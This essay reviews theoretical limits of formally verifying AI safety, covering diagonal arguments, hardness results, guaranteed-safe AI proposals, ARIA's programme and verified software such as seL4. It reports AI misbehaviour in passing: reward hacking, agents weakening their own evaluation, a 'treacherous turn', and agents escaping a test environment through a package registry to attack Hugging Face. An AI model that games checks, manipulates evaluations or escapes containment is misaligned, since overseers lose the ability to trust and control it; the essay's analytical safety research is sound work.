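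If the AI system is accurate, G only runs programs that halt, so G always halts. People who trust the system can therefore prove that G halts. But the system itself can never reach the verdict that G halts. If it did, someone could give G its own text and the record of that verdict. G would then have to return something different from what it returns, which is impossible.

The proof is valid, but its definition of human-level reasoning makes the result sound more alarming than it is. The people solve the problem by assuming that the system is accurate, which the system cannot safely assume in its own verdicts. A new system that assumes the old one is accurate could certify G, though it would fail on a new program built from its own records, as Panigrahy and Sharan point out.

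The limit applies to every accurate system, including a trivial one that always abstains, so it does not begin at human level either. A system could outperform people on every other problem and still fail the definition because of this one. The paper extends the result to programs that avoid harmful states, where a single safe program is again enough to prove it.

### Do ordinary systems run into these limits?

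These proofs rely on programs constructed specifically to defeat verifiers. To see how often a test would miss unsafe programs that weren't constructed this way, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6 percent were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. Running them for 32 steps cut this to 0.2 percent. At 64 steps the test missed only two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and at 128 steps it missed none.

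Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction arises in adversarial cases, not typical ones. That is right for these programs, but programs of 24 instructions have little room for a copy of a verifier.

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that the worst case is what matters for advanced AI. A capable system is a powerful optimiser, so if its objective is wrong, it will search for the rare cases in which its safeguards fail.

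This is a good argument against relying on tests. Only two of Pérez-Acle's roughly 35,000 unsafe programs passed the 64-step test. But if the forbidden operation earned extra reward, a model could find such programs during training and be reinforced for writing them, just as it could for exploiting a rare flaw in a proof checker.

The argument is much weaker against a sound verifier. A system cannot find a certificate for a false claim, however hard it searches, because none exists. Training that rewards certificates also doesn't favour Pérez-Acle's program q, which never gets one. Optimisation can still exploit a bug in the proof checker or a weak specification, but better checkers and specifications can fix those problems, and neither problem sets a level of capability above which proof fails.

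Requiring certificates can rule out safe systems, and may rule out a larger share of them as systems grow. Pérez-Acle also examined every possible system of a simple kind with three, four or five internal states. A crude check accepted a system only if the forbidden operation appeared nowhere in it. The check never accepted an unsafe system, but the share of safe systems it accepted fell from 71.9 percent with three states to 47.3 percent with five. An exact method could still classify all the systems, so the decline shows the weakness of this check and not a limit on verification. But developers who use only certified systems may have to give up better ones that lack a certificate, and competition could make that hard.

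### The cost of checking flexible systems

Yao also claims to prove that verification becomes intractable as capability grows. Capability here means *expressiveness*, the range of functions a system can represent. In the proof, the system takes m-bit inputs and can represent any logical formula in m true-or-false variables.

For any such formula, we can build a policy that acts safely on inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on inputs that make it false. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, so verifying that such policies are safe is just as hard as deciding whether a formula is always true. That problem is *coNP-complete*. A single counterexample proves that a formula is not always true, but no known method settles every case quickly, and none exists unless P equals NP.

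This much is correct and resembles the older result that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. But it concerns the worst case and does not establish a level of capability at which verification suddenly fails.

Yao then argues that the result covers realistic safety standards. The proof works for any tolerated error rate below 1 in 2ᵐ, since a formula that is false even once gives an error rate of at least 1 in 2ᵐ. Yao expects society to demand an error rate of at most one in a billion from powerful AI, and writes that verifying this is intractable for any sufficiently complex system.

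The region the proof covers shrinks as systems become more complex. Since 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion, the proof covers a tolerance of one in a billion only if m is 29 or less. With m that small, there are at most about 537 million inputs, and a computer can try them all. If m is 300, the proof covers only tolerances below about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹.

For larger systems, random testing can often answer the question. If a system makes no errors on three billion random inputs, its error rate is below one in a billion with 95 percent confidence. This isn't a proof, and it assumes the test inputs resemble those in actual use and the system behaves the same way when tested. Even one failure might also be unacceptable. But the coNP result doesn't rule out such testing.

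The paper also states, without proof, that verification is easy when m is below log₂ d + 2, with the logarithm rounded up, and as hard as breaking a cipher from that threshold on. This cannot be right if d is the number of parameters, as it is elsewhere in the paper, because at the threshold there are fewer than eight possible inputs per parameter. A network with a million parameters would reach the threshold at 22 bits, which allows about 4.2 million inputs, and testing all of them would be easy.

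Two other arguments in the paper also fail:

- **The hidden trigger.** Yao describes a policy with a secret key that supposedly makes its unsafe behaviour hard to detect. But the policy misbehaves on about half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss the problem only about once in a million attempts. A trigger that responded to a single secret input would be much harder to find.
- **The vanishing set of safe systems.** Yao claims that robustly safe networks make up a set of zero volume among all possible networks. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its parameters. In that case, a network with more than the required margin stays safe under any small enough change, so it lies inside a region of safe networks with positive volume. In Yao's own experiment, 0.372 percent of 50,000 random policies met the safety threshold.

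### Large task spaces

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much people and AI systems need to communicate before they agree on what is good. In the model, N agents must agree on M objectives, each of which assigns a score to every possible state of the world. The agents exchange messages until their expected scores are probably close. Capability is not itself a variable in the model, but a system that can take on more complicated tasks will face a larger number of states, D.

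Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits the agents must exchange grows in proportion to M and to the square of N. For one broad class of exchanges, it also grows in proportion to D, which can be enormous, since 100 yes-or-no facts about the world give about 10³⁰ possible states. Nayebi concludes that with large task spaces and limited samples, "reward hacking is globally inevitable", because samples will contain too few of the rare states in which a mistake does great harm.

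If a harmful situation comes up once in a million cases, a million random tests have a 37 percent chance of missing it. An untested situation gives a system an opportunity to game its measure, but whether it does so depends on how it generalizes from what it learned in other situations. Calling reward hacking inevitable is therefore too strong.

The result is also about agreement and sampling, and a formal proof doesn't need to sample states. For example, Dafny's proof about the absolute-value program covers infinitely many inputs in two cases. Large task spaces are a problem for proof when a system has no such structure to exploit, or when nobody can say which states are harmful. Nayebi advises concentrating oversight on the parts of the task space that matter most for safety, which would also make a specification easier to write.

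### Agents that weaken their own evaluation

Wang and Huang conjecture a capability threshold that concerns the evaluation, not the proof. They measure capability by B, the total effort an agent can divide among the qualities of its work. Below some level B\*, which they call the Goodhart regime, they expect the agent to take its evaluation as given and put its effort into the qualities that affect its score. Above B\*, which they call the Campbell regime, they expect the agent to also spend effort making its work harder to assess, so that the evaluation covers fewer qualities.

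The argument compares how much the agent gains from one more unit of effort on ordinary work and on manipulation. With a small budget, ordinary work has a very high return, so manipulation isn't worthwhile. As the budget grows, the return on ordinary work falls. Wang and Huang assume that the return on manipulation grows with capability, so the two returns must be equal at some point, which they call B\*.

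They acknowledge that they have not shown that the advantage of manipulation keeps rising with B. If it rises and falls, the two returns may be equal at several values of B. There would then be no single threshold, and the agent could start manipulating, stop, and start again as it became more capable.

The assumption about manipulation matters even more. Suppose ordinary work returns 0.5/√B. If manipulation always returns 0.05, the threshold is at B = 100. If manipulation returns 0.4/√B, ordinary work always returns more, so manipulation is never worthwhile. It is also never worthwhile if the agent cannot affect the evaluation. Whether a threshold exists may therefore depend on how developers build the evaluation.

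Wang and Huang also conjecture that the designer may be worse off with an agent just above B\* than with a weaker one. They link this to the "treacherous turn" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and defects once it is strong. In their model, the agent's goals stay the same and only its budget changes.

They argue that evaluation declines because more capable agents produce longer and more intricate work, which a fixed evaluation captures less well. This is plausible for human raters and for models that grade other models, but less so for a proof checker. A longer proof takes more time to check, but its length doesn't make the checker accept a false theorem. To cheat, an agent would have to find a bug, change the specification, or produce a proof too large for anyone to recheck independently. Those are real risks, but the conjecture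 doesn't show that they become unavoidable at some budget.

### Which thresholds hold

| Source | What stands for capability | Claim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan | Complexity of one interaction | Some compliant cases are too complex to certify | Mistaken as a general claim |
| Pérez-Acle | Length of a program | Every sound verifier misses a safe program slightly longer than itself | Proved, but longer programs can still have certificates |
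| Pérez-Acle | Memory of a program | A checker that always answers correctly needs about as much memory as the programs it judges | Proved, but only for checkers that never abstain |
| Panigrahy and Sharan | Matching people on every problem | An accurate, trusted system cannot do this | Proved, but for weak systems as well as strong ones |
| Yao | Input length | Verifying that a system is safe on every input is coNP-complete | Proved for the worst case, with no sharp threshold |
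| Yao | Input length compared with the number of parameters | Verification changes from easy to hard at a specific point | Mistaken |
| Nayebi | Number of possible states | Agreement becomes more costly as the number grows | Proved for a class of exchanges, with no threshold |
| Wang and Huang | Budget of effort | Above B\*, agents degrade their evaluation | Conjectured |

None of these results gives a level of capability above which a system cannot have a safety proof.

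### Finding a proof and checking one

Most of the hardness results concern a verifier that has to reach its answer without help. Checking a proof that somebody else has found can take far less computation. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each step, a blind search may have to try about a trillion combinations, while a checker only has to go through the 40 steps.

A proof checker therefore doesn't need to be as capable as the system that writes the proofs. In *proof-carrying code*, which Pérez-Acle mentions as an existing safeguard, each program comes with a proof of its safety, and the recipient runs it only if the proof passes. This rejects safe programs that come without a proof, but it leaves finding the proof to whoever wants the program to run.

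Greater capability can help verification, because a more capable system can find proofs that a weaker one cannot. In two small examples, a Claude agent supplied most of the certificates that Silva and colleagues' tool could not find, and Claude models wrote the proof for con-leche.

In Yao's construction, however, a proof that a policy is safe may be impractically long, although one bad input is enough to show that a policy is unsafe. Most computer scientists expect that some safe policies have no short proof of safety in any system of rules.

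A checker can get around part of this problem by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind person has two pens that look identical to them, and a friend says that the colours differ. The person hides the pens, randomly swaps them or leaves them alone, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the pens were the same colour, the friend would answer correctly 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts, so 20 correct answers give the person strong evidence of a difference they can't see.

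This is an *interactive proof*. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the general result as background. A weak verifier can use enough well-chosen random questions to check the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power about any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. That includes the coNP-complete problem in Yao's proof. The verifier accepts a small chance of error, and the prover may need far more computing power than anyone has.

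Capable systems also create more work for checkers because they write larger programs, which need longer proofs. The largest Lean projects are already hard to check independently. Whether verification keeps up will depend partly on whether developers ask these systems for programs that are easy to prove safe, or only for programs that score well.

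## What a safety proof covers and what it leaves open

A capable AI system may find a safety proof that no person could. But the proof would establish only a specific claim about a mathematical model of the system being verified. A simple system such as a water heater shows what this leaves out.

A controller reads a thermometer once a minute and decides whether to heat the water for the next minute. The specification requires that the water never exceed 80 degrees. The model assumes that the thermometer is exact, that a minute of heating adds at most 3 degrees, and that the water never warms up on its own. The controller heats the water only if the thermometer shows 75 degrees or less. The proof uses an invariant, the statement that the water is at 78 degrees or below:

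1. The water starts cold, so the statement holds at the start.
2. If the water is at 75 degrees or below, a minute of heating takes it to 78 at most. If it is above 75, the controller doesn't heat it. Either way, the statement still holds a minute later.
3. Water at 78 degrees or below is not above 80.

*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes this as the usual form of a safety proof. Each part concerns a single state or step, but together the parts cover a heater that runs forever.

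### Why some behaviour has no certificate

The *unverified region* is the behaviour that the verifier in use does not certify. Behaviour can be unverified for four reasons, each of which needs a different response.

The specification may not mention the behaviour. Suppose the developers also let the controller run the water pump, and train it to supply as much hot water as possible. It may run the pump so hard that the pump soon breaks. The proof about temperature still holds, because the specification doesn't mention the pump. Somebody has to notice the omission and add a requirement for the pump, and a faster verifier would not help with that.

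A claim may also be true but unprovable in the chosen theory. Suppose a program searches through every proof in a theory T and boils the water if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. The program is safe exactly when T is *consistent*, meaning it proves no contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if T is consistent, the program is safe, but T can't prove it. The developer can move to a stronger theory or, more sensibly, remove the search from the program.

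Some claims have proofs that would take too much computation to find or check. Kang and Kim give the example of checking every state of a real computer, which has billions of bits of memory. Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that no procedure can be sound, cover every input without rejecting any aligned system, and run in polynomial time. Agarwal suggests verifying a limited range of inputs instead. A narrow range helps if few of the network's units switch on or off within it, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard even for inputs within a given range. Developers can also simplify the system, or accept a verifier that rejects some aligned systems.

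Finally, the model may be wrong about the world. If the thermometer reads 6 degrees too low, it shows 75 when the water is at 81, and the controller heats the water to 84. The proof is still correct about the model. The developers need to test the thermometer and then prove the claim under weaker assumptions. If they allow for an error of up to 2 degrees, a reading of 75 means the water is at 77 or below, so a minute of heating takes it to 80 at most, and the same controller still meets the specification.

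If the specification omits something or the model is wrong, the verifier still accepts the proof and nobody gets a warning. The problem is easier to notice when a claim has no proof or takes too much computation to check, because the verifier doesn't accept it.

### What has to be true besides the proof

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before an accepted proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe.

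| Condition | What can happen otherwise | Can anyone prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | It accepts something that isn't a proof | In principle, but that proof also needs a trusted checker |
| The theory is consistent | It proves a false claim | Only in another theory, whose consistency is then in question |
| The definitions, including the specification, capture what people mean by safety | The system meets the specification and is still unsafe | No |
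| The model matches the deployed system | The model is safe and the system isn't | No |

Bugs in proof checkers violate the first condition. The proof for the con-leche kernel addresses that condition but assumes that a particular set theory is consistent.

If T is consistent, its proof that something never happens is correct. Suppose T proved that the modelled heater never exceeds 80 degrees, but the model exceeds that at minute 5,000. T can prove the result of any finite calculation, including one of the first 5,000 minutes, so it would prove both the claim and its opposite and be inconsistent. Consistency is not enough for a claim that something eventually happens. A consistent theory can prove that a program eventually stops when it never does, because no finite run of the program contradicts that claim.

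Nobody can prove that the model matches the machine or that a specification matches an intention, because in each case one side of the comparison is outside mathematics. Developers often write a new specification for each system, so Kang and Kim overstate how much is shared when they write that different proofs can share everything except the match between model and machine. But the proofs do share the assumption that T is consistent. This one well-studied assumption replaces a separate unproved claim about every program, which is a considerable gain.

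The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how a safety proof can fail to protect a system if it relies on a wrong description of that system. OpenAI's agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment, but they escaped through its package registry, a component for fetching software and the only one with limited internet access. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face. Kang and Kim explain that the tests had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. Nobody had proved the environment secure. A proof that made the same assumption about the registry would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

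### How selection finds a small gap

A gap in what a proof covers may look too small to matter if few policies exploit it. Suppose every policy in a large pool meets its specification, but 0.1 percent exploit something that the specification or the model leaves out. A developer who picks one at random has a 0.1 percent chance of getting an exploiter.

Now suppose the developer draws n policies and keeps the one with the highest score. If exploiters score higher than all honest policies, the developer keeps an exploiter whenever the sample contains one. The chance of that is

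1 − 0.999ⁿ

This gives 0.095 for the best of 100 policies and 0.63 for the best of 1,000. The calculation assumes that the draws are independent and the developer selects on score alone. The result also depends heavily on how much the exploit raises the score, and exploiters might outscore only 99 percent of honest policies.

| Policies drawn | Chance of keeping an exploiter if it beats all honest policies | Chance if it beats 99% of them |
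|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.003% |

In the last column, more selection eventually removes the exploiters. A sample of 1,000 contains about ten honest policies that outscore them, so one of those almost always wins.

Selection doesn't make some gaps in a specification any more likely to be exploited. Suppose the heater's specification doesn't mention its warning light, and the light has no effect on the score. A policy that misuses the light has no advantage, so its chance of selection stays at 0.1 percent however many policies the developer draws. If misusing the light lowers the score, the chance falls.

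The thermometer is a more dangerous gap because a controller rewarded for hot water can earn more if the thermometer reads low, which it could cause by, for example, letting cold water run past it. Developers can look for the most urgent gaps by listing what could raise the reward and checking whether the specification and the model cover it.

These percentages don't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because it doesn't draw from a fixed pool. As with a rare flaw in a proof checker, training may never find the exploit, but if it does and the exploit earns reward, training reinforces it.

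### The proposals for guaranteed safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. They want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet the required specification. In their example, terrorists use AI to design and release a virus. The design software, computer chips, DNA synthesis machines and drones would all require proofs of safety, so any of them could stop the attack.

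They base their argument that no other path exists on a different theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. They reason that, since computers have finitely many states, a safety property that has no proof must have some way to fail, and a powerful AI may find it.

If a single computer, described in full, has no weakness, then a proof of that exists, because checking every state would be a proof. But that proof could be impossibly long, so failing to find one doesn't show that the computer has a weakness. A proof also doesn't rule out attacks that the model of the computer leaves out. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

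Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a more cautious approach with three parts. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

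"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades each part of its framework, including the world model and the specification, by how much safety it would provide. The lowest grade for world models is having none. A middle grade is a model that experts have audited, and the highest needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The highest grade of specification would include everything people want in every situation, and nobody knows how to write one.

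Dalrymple and colleagues also recognise the danger of Goodhart's law, and they propose specifications that a system can satisfy completely, which relieves the pressure to optimise further. In the example with 1,000 policies, a developer who deployed any policy that met the specification would keep the risk at 0.1 percent. But the risk goes back up to 63 percent if the developer picks the highest-scoring policy, as a company competing on performance would want to.

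### Objections to proofs about neural networks

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, argued that large neural networks are far too big to verify and that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. In exact arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 1. With the 32-bit numbers that many programs use, it gives 0, because the computer rounds the first result back to 100,000,000. A proof that ignores rounding may therefore not apply to the network that runs. Developers can fix this by modelling the rounding, but that makes verification harder.

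Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept the point about size. They expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. A network would learn a task, and other AI tools would then extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that a verifier can check.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that learned to add binary numbers. An automated tool turned what the network had learned into Python code, and the researchers used Dafny to prove that the method works for all numbers, including those outside the training set. This shows that the approach can work, but addition has a short, exact method that people already knew. Nobody knows whether a language model's skills can be written in a form short enough to verify.

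Hatfield-Dodds expects ordinary code to remain worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If so, developers will keep using neural networks for those tasks, and someone will still have to deal with the risks. A safe tool can also become part of an unsafe system. For example, someone can repeatedly ask a tool what a robot should do next and have the robot carry out each answer. A proof about the tool's answers may not cover what the robot does.

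Omohundro's main reply is that we can verify the network's proposed actions instead of the network itself. The network can submit each action with a proof that it is safe, and a gatekeeper can block any action whose proof fails. This answers the objection about size, since checking the proof doesn't require understanding the network. But the proof now has to show what the action will do in the world.

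### Objections to the model of the world

Hatfield-Dodds argues that a world model only moves the problem, because developers then have to show that the model matches reality closely enough. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes a similar objection from Andrew Dickson. In his example, engineers had a guarantee that the software on the Perseverance Mars lander would run correctly, but not that the lander would reach the ground safely or that no transistor would fail.

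Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a given machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system. That would help against a swapped proof or altered software, but people would still need to trust that the hardware matched its design.

Ammann's main answer is that a model can be useful without being exact if it includes everything that might happen. Such a model is called a *sound overapproximation*. The heater's revised model was one because it allowed for any thermometer error of up to 2 degrees without predicting the actual error. A sound overapproximation doesn't need complete measurements of the world either, provided its ranges are wide enough.

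A cautious model also rules out more actions that are safe. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help the virus enter a human cell, instead of simulating a whole human body. This check would block some useful gene therapies. It would also miss some harmful DNA sequences, because a sequence can cause harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin.

Hatfield-Dodds said that verifying whether DNA is safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro has since described a more modest goal, in which a biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe and developers would only have to prove that a DNA synthesis machine can't make anything else. This is far more practical, but it guarantees less than the 2023 paper described, in which biochemical design software would produce only designs that were provably safe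 for humans. The proof would show that the machine follows the board's list, and people would still have to trust the board's judgement about which sequences are safe.

Human behaviour is harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing a range of possible behaviour for each person and proving safety for all of it. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, one reader asked how anyone could do this for human psychology. If the model allows any response to a message, including a harmful one, no message is provably safe. If it excludes some responses, someone has to justify the exclusion, and a persuasive AI might be able to elicit exactly those responses. Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and considers it better suited to domains that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids.

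Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the general objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This reply is weak because carrying out a plan requires predicting only that plan's results, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try.

Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Testing, for instance, assumes that the tests resemble actual use. A proof based on a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit. So a proof's dependence on assumptions isn't a reason to prefer testing, though it is a reason not to call the result a guarantee without stating those assumptions.

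Their remaining reply is that a proof can allow for errors in the model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is then safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.0001 for the heater, which takes one step a minute, this gives lower bounds of 87 percent for a day and 36 percent for a week. The true figures may be much higher, since many errors in a model are harmless.

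However, ε has to be right for the policy that the developers deploy. Suppose they measure how often the thermometer misreads while an ordinary controller runs the heater. If training then produces a controller that has learned to make the thermometer misread, their estimate of ε will be too low. Optimising the policy can therefore make a model less accurate in use, even if the model itself has not changed.

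The objections about size and rounding concern how hard it is to prove things about neural networks, and better methods or simpler systems can reduce that difficulty. The objections about Mars landers, DNA and human psychology would remain even if proofs were easy to find. They are strongest when the proof must model living things or people, and much weaker when it only covers what a program or a machine will do.

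### What became of the proposals

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple originally directed. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

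Both parts of the plan have changed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have many of the abilities the work required. The programme therefore stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI.

In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a revised plan, the new director Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million meant for specialised AI to open-source tools for modelling and verification. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is due to end in late 2027.

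The first applications are in cybersecurity, where the objections about modelling the world are weakest. There is some evidence that proofs can help there. Ammann cites a US military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. In 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. A proof about a firewall can rule out particular ways of breaking in, but it can't show that a power grid is safe.

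Dalrymple also expects the tools to help train AI models, because feedback from a trusted proof checker is "much harder" to reward hack than feedback from tests. The checker makes it harder for a model to earn reward with a program that works only on the tested inputs. It doesn't help when the specification is weak, as Tan found when a model earned its reward with a program that returned 0.

Ammann acknowledges this problem in the plan. As AI systems do more of the work of finding proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is therefore also funding tools that help people examine both, for example by searching for counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

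## Handling behaviour that cannot be verified

With better specifications and tools, developers can verify more behaviour, but some will remain unverified, and they have to decide how to handle it.

### Refusing what has no certificate

The simplest policy is to run nothing without a certificate. This can rule out a lot of good programs, so the question is whether what remains is enough. In Theorem 4, Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper who must admit certain programs because somebody depends on them, and must refuse every program that breaks a rule. Other programs keep the rule, but nobody needs them. The gatekeeper can do the job with any checkable set A that satisfies

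programs it must admit ⊆ A ⊆ programs that keep the rule

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If the gatekeeper has to answer yes or no every time, A must be decidable. If some programs can wait forever for an answer, A only has to be confirmable.

Suppose a coding agent writes scripts that must never change anything in the tests folder, and a script can change a file only with a write command. A strict check accepts only scripts that contain no write command. A looser check also accepts a write command if it spells out the name of a file outside the tests folder.

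| Script | Keeps the rule? | Strict check | Looser check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts the errors in a log | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| Saves a chart as "chart.png" | Yes | Refuses | Accepts |
| Saves a file under a name the user types, after making sure it is outside the tests folder | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
| Contains a command to overwrite a test but never reaches it | Yes | Refuses | Refuses |
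| Overwrites a failing test | No | Refuses | Refuses |

Both checks are sound, but the strict one rejects three of the four good scripts and the looser one rejects two. If the owner needs only the log counter and the chart, the looser check is enough. If the owner also needs the third script, the developer could require all scripts to save files through one standard function that has been proved safe. But if the owner insists on admitting every script that keeps the rule, no check will work, because compliance with this kind of rule is not confirmable.

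Pérez-Acle cites eBPF, the part of Linux that lets users add small programs to the core of the operating system, as an example of a real gatekeeper. The eBPF verifier accepts only programs it can prove safe.

A crude check can reject nearly all the useful systems that obey a rule. Pérez-Acle tested a check for the rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret. The check accepted only systems that never publish anything. Among all systems with three internal states, it accepted 35.3 percent of those that obeyed the rule. With five states, it accepted 10.9 percent.

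Refusal has two other weaknesses. The rule may not cover the kind of gaming that matters. For example, an agent that never touches the tests folder can still write code that works only on the tests. Refusing can also be dangerous when a system has to keep acting, as a car on a motorway has to keep steering, though a water heater can safely stay off until a certificate is available.

### Limiting how long a program runs

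A developer can instead stop every program after T steps. Whether a program breaks a rule within T steps is always decidable, because the developer can run it for T steps in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, and observe it. A checker that is always right can't reach the same verdict much sooner by reading the program. Pérez-Acle's Theorem 3 proves this with a *diagonal argument*, in which a program does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

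1. Suppose a checker always decides correctly whether a program performs a forbidden operation within T steps, and always finishes well before T.
2. Write a program d that runs this checker on d's own text.
3. If the verdict is that d is safe, d immediately performs the forbidden operation. If the verdict is that d is unsafe, d stops without doing anything.
4. Either way the verdict is wrong, so no such checker exists.

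The checker can avoid this only by taking so long that d has no time left to react. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, one checker ran each program for half the limit. With a limit of 1,024 steps, it reached its verdict after 513 steps, and d performed the forbidden operation at step 515.

An always-correct checker must therefore run for nearly T steps on some programs, up to a constant factor for the overhead of running one program inside another. Those programs can be very short, since d only has to store the number T, and a limit of a trillion steps takes about 40 bits to write down. In the worst case, checking a program in advance is not much faster than running it in a sandbox.

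This is practical when T is small. Ethereum, for example, limits the computation in every transaction by charging for it. But the guarantee covers only the first T steps on the inputs the developer tried, so the program also has to stop after T steps when deployed. And if the program interacts with its surroundings, the sandbox has to respond as the real world would.

A time limit also changes the rule. Pérez-Acle ran each short program twice, with a different secret each time, and compared what the two runs had published when time ran out. At a limit of 1,024 steps, 918 programs failed although they satisfied the original rule. Each would publish the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but its speed depended on the secret, so one run was ahead when the test stopped and would still have been ahead at a longer limit.

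Deadlines can also create new ways to game a measure. The customer-service agent that closes requests and promises to reply later would fail a rule that every customer must get a reply within a day, but it could pass by sending everyone a useless reply after 23 hours.

### Building from proved parts

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing systems so that their properties can be proved, instead of trying to verify whatever training produces. Developers would start with a few parts that provably have some property, and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. For example, if every part turns a number between 0 and 1 into a number between 0 and 1, then any chain of those parts does too, which means one short proof covers infinitely many systems.

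Some useful properties of individual components do not hold when the components are combined. If a summariser leaves out at most 5 percent of the facts in a text, two such summarisers run in sequence can leave out nearly 10 percent.

Melo and colleagues care most about halting. Each layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so a network with finitely many layers always finishes. Halting is harder to guarantee for a language model, because it keeps writing until it produces an end marker, and it may never produce one. Developers solve this by stopping the model after a fixed number of steps. If an agent calls the model in a loop, the loop needs a limit too.

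A program that always halts may still not do what its users want. For example, a program that returns 0 for every input always halts. Melo and colleagues accept this, but argue that halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned. That is true only if the possible inputs are also limited. The agent that writes sorting programs finishes every task, but it games its measure only if a machine M halts, so no general method can decide whether such agents stay honest.

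If a system can receive only a limited set of inputs, testing them all could in principle verify its behaviour, though Melo and colleagues acknowledge that this is impractical. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a guarantee may no longer hold when the system modifies itself, but the approach still works if every new version must also consist of approved parts.

Melo and colleagues also suggest a less demanding design that does not require checking all inputs. A program called a *judge* approves or rejects each output before release. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that the judge approves every released output, provided that the system and the judge always halt and that every input has an acceptable default.

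If the judge is a proxy for the true objective, such as a test suite, the design guarantees only a high score on that proxy, which a reward-hacking system already achieves. Melo and colleagues assume that a judge capturing the true objective already exists, and they say that defining one is the main difficulty in practice.

They also suggest subtracting a growing time penalty from the reward. Suppose a task is worth between 0 and 10 points and the penalty is one point per minute. After ten minutes every outcome has a negative value, so a system that maximised this reward would stop by then. But a trained system may not maximise its reward exactly, so only a hard cut-off guarantees that it stops. The penalty could also encourage gaming, since copying the expected answers is usually quicker than solving the problem.

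### What verified software has achieved

seL4 and CompCert are well-known examples of software built together with its proof. seL4 is a *microkernel*, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. CompCert is a *compiler*, which translates C programs into instructions for a processor.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since the team completed the main proof in 2009, despite continual testing and over a decade of use. In the same period, it says, people found small defects in every kind of code that the proof did not cover, including start-up code, and in assumptions about the hardware. This is the project's own account, but independent researchers have tested CompCert, a verified compiler. They used a tool called Csmith to look for programs that an early version would translate wrongly,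 and found none in about six years of processor time. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

Verifying seL4 and CompCert took a great deal of work. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that seL4's 8,700 lines of C needed about 165,000 lines of proof. When the team added one feature, updating the proofs took about a person-year. CompCert has more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler code.

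AI is reducing the effort that proofs require. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), researchers had Claude Code, an AI programming tool, write a correctness proof for part of a compiler. They guided it and reviewed the results but wrote none of the formal proof themselves. Donaldson also expects AI to make it easier to repair proofs when the code changes.

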